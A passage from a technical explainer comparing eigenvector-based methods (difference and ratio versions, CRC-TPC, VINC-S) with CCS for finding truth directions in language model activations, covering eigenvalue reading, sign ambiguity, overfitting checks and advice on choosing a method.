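The difference version still favors prominent features, though less than CRC-TPC does. If truth gives scores of 1 and −1 and a rival feature gives 4 and −2, O is 2 for truth and 16 for the rival, so the difference version picks the rival. The CCS loss does too, but the ratio version picks truth. The ratio version also addresses Burns and colleagues' objection about scale, because stretching the activations along any direction doesn't change the best achievable ratio.

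The ratio version needs more data because it ignores scale. With n pairs and at least 2n − 2 dimensions, the ratio is typically exactly zero throughout a space of n − 1 dimensions. With 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, that space has 599 dimensions, and the equation gives no way to choose among its directions. As with an overfitted CCS probe, the remedies are to keep far fewer dimensions than pairs or to penalize nearly flat directions, here by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. The difference version doesn't have this problem, because O is close to zero for a nearly flat direction.

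### Reading the eigenvalues

An eigendecomposition returns a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue. In the difference version, the eigenvalue is the O of that direction. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Several large eigenvalues suggest that the pairs differ consistently in several ways, and eigenvalues of similar size throughout suggest that no contrast dominates. The ranking check for new pairs uses these eigenvalues and needs no labels or restarts.

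The mismatched pairs used to check for overfitting can also provide a threshold for "standing out", which Schouten and Bloem don't offer. One way to get it is to shuffle the x⁻ activations among the questions and recompute the eigenvalues 20 times, reshuffling each time. Real eigenvalues no larger than the highest shuffled one could be due to chance. Eigenvalues depend on the scale of the activations, so they can be compared within a layer but not between layers.

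A near tie between the two largest eigenvalues also makes the top eigenvector unstable. If a 2×2 matrix has 10 and 9.8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a new sample of questions adds 0.2 to the off-diagonal entries, the top eigenvector turns by 32°. With 10 and 2 on the diagonal, the same change turns it by only 1.4°. A method without random starts therefore still has to be repeated on different samples of questions.

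Several large eigenvalues can also be intended. Schouten and Bloem found their three directions for truth and polarity in statements about cities by stacking the displacements from all six pairings of each statement's four versions and taking the top three eigenvectors.

### What an eigenvector doesn't settle

If θ is an eigenvector, so is −θ, with the same eigenvalue. Choosing the sign therefore requires a few labels or other outside information. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a majority vote over labeled examples at each layer. VINC-S has the same problem even though it uses labels, because its supervised term squares the gap between true and false texts, which discards the gap's sign.

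The largest eigenvalue can also belong to the wrong feature, as happened with sentiment on COPA. On RTE, the top principal component of the displacements at the answer word was 49% accurate, while the second was 68% accurate. The top component also tracked the random words in Laurito and colleagues' test, so removing the random starts doesn't remove distractors.

We can use labels on easy questions to choose among the top five directions as well as to set the sign. With 25 labels, a direction that is 90% accurate is easy to pick out, since a useless one has a 0.4% chance of getting 20 or more right with whichever sign fits the labels better. A direction that is 70% accurate is harder to identify because it would get about 17 or 18 right, and there is a 16% chance that at least one of four useless directions would get 18 or more.

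Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to separate the best truth direction for classifying texts from the best one for editing activations, where researchers add a vector to make the model treat a false statement as true. These directions differ when the model represents another feature at an oblique angle to the truth direction. Sums of activations seem suited to classification and displacements to editing, but both give the same eigenvectors in reverse order, so solving either eigenproblem doesn't separate the two directions.

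### Choosing a method

The difference version is the best starting point for a linear probe. It has no λ to tune, works with fewer pairs than dimensions, and matched CCS wherever CCS was stable. It is worth running at both the answer word and the period, and checking the eigenvalues before the accuracy. If the eigenvalues are flat, better pairs are likely to help more than a different method.

CRC-TPC takes almost no extra computation and is useful as a comparison. Canavan and colleagues still included it beside CCS in 2026. If its predictions differ greatly from those of the difference version, shared content is probably dominating the displacements, which makes CRC-TPC the less trustworthy of the two. The ratio version is worth adding when there are clearly more pairs than dimensions, especially if truth may be a weak feature.

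Tuning λ makes sense only with labels, and anyone with enough labels for the real task can train a logistic regression instead. Tuning is easier to justify when only easier questions have labels, because the labels then set a single number and the probe is less likely to learn human mistakes from them. VINC-S is an option when every question already has several wordings, but the evidence doesn't justify writing paraphrases just for it.

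CCS is still the right choice for reproducing published results or for training nonlinear probes, which none of these eigenvector methods can produce.
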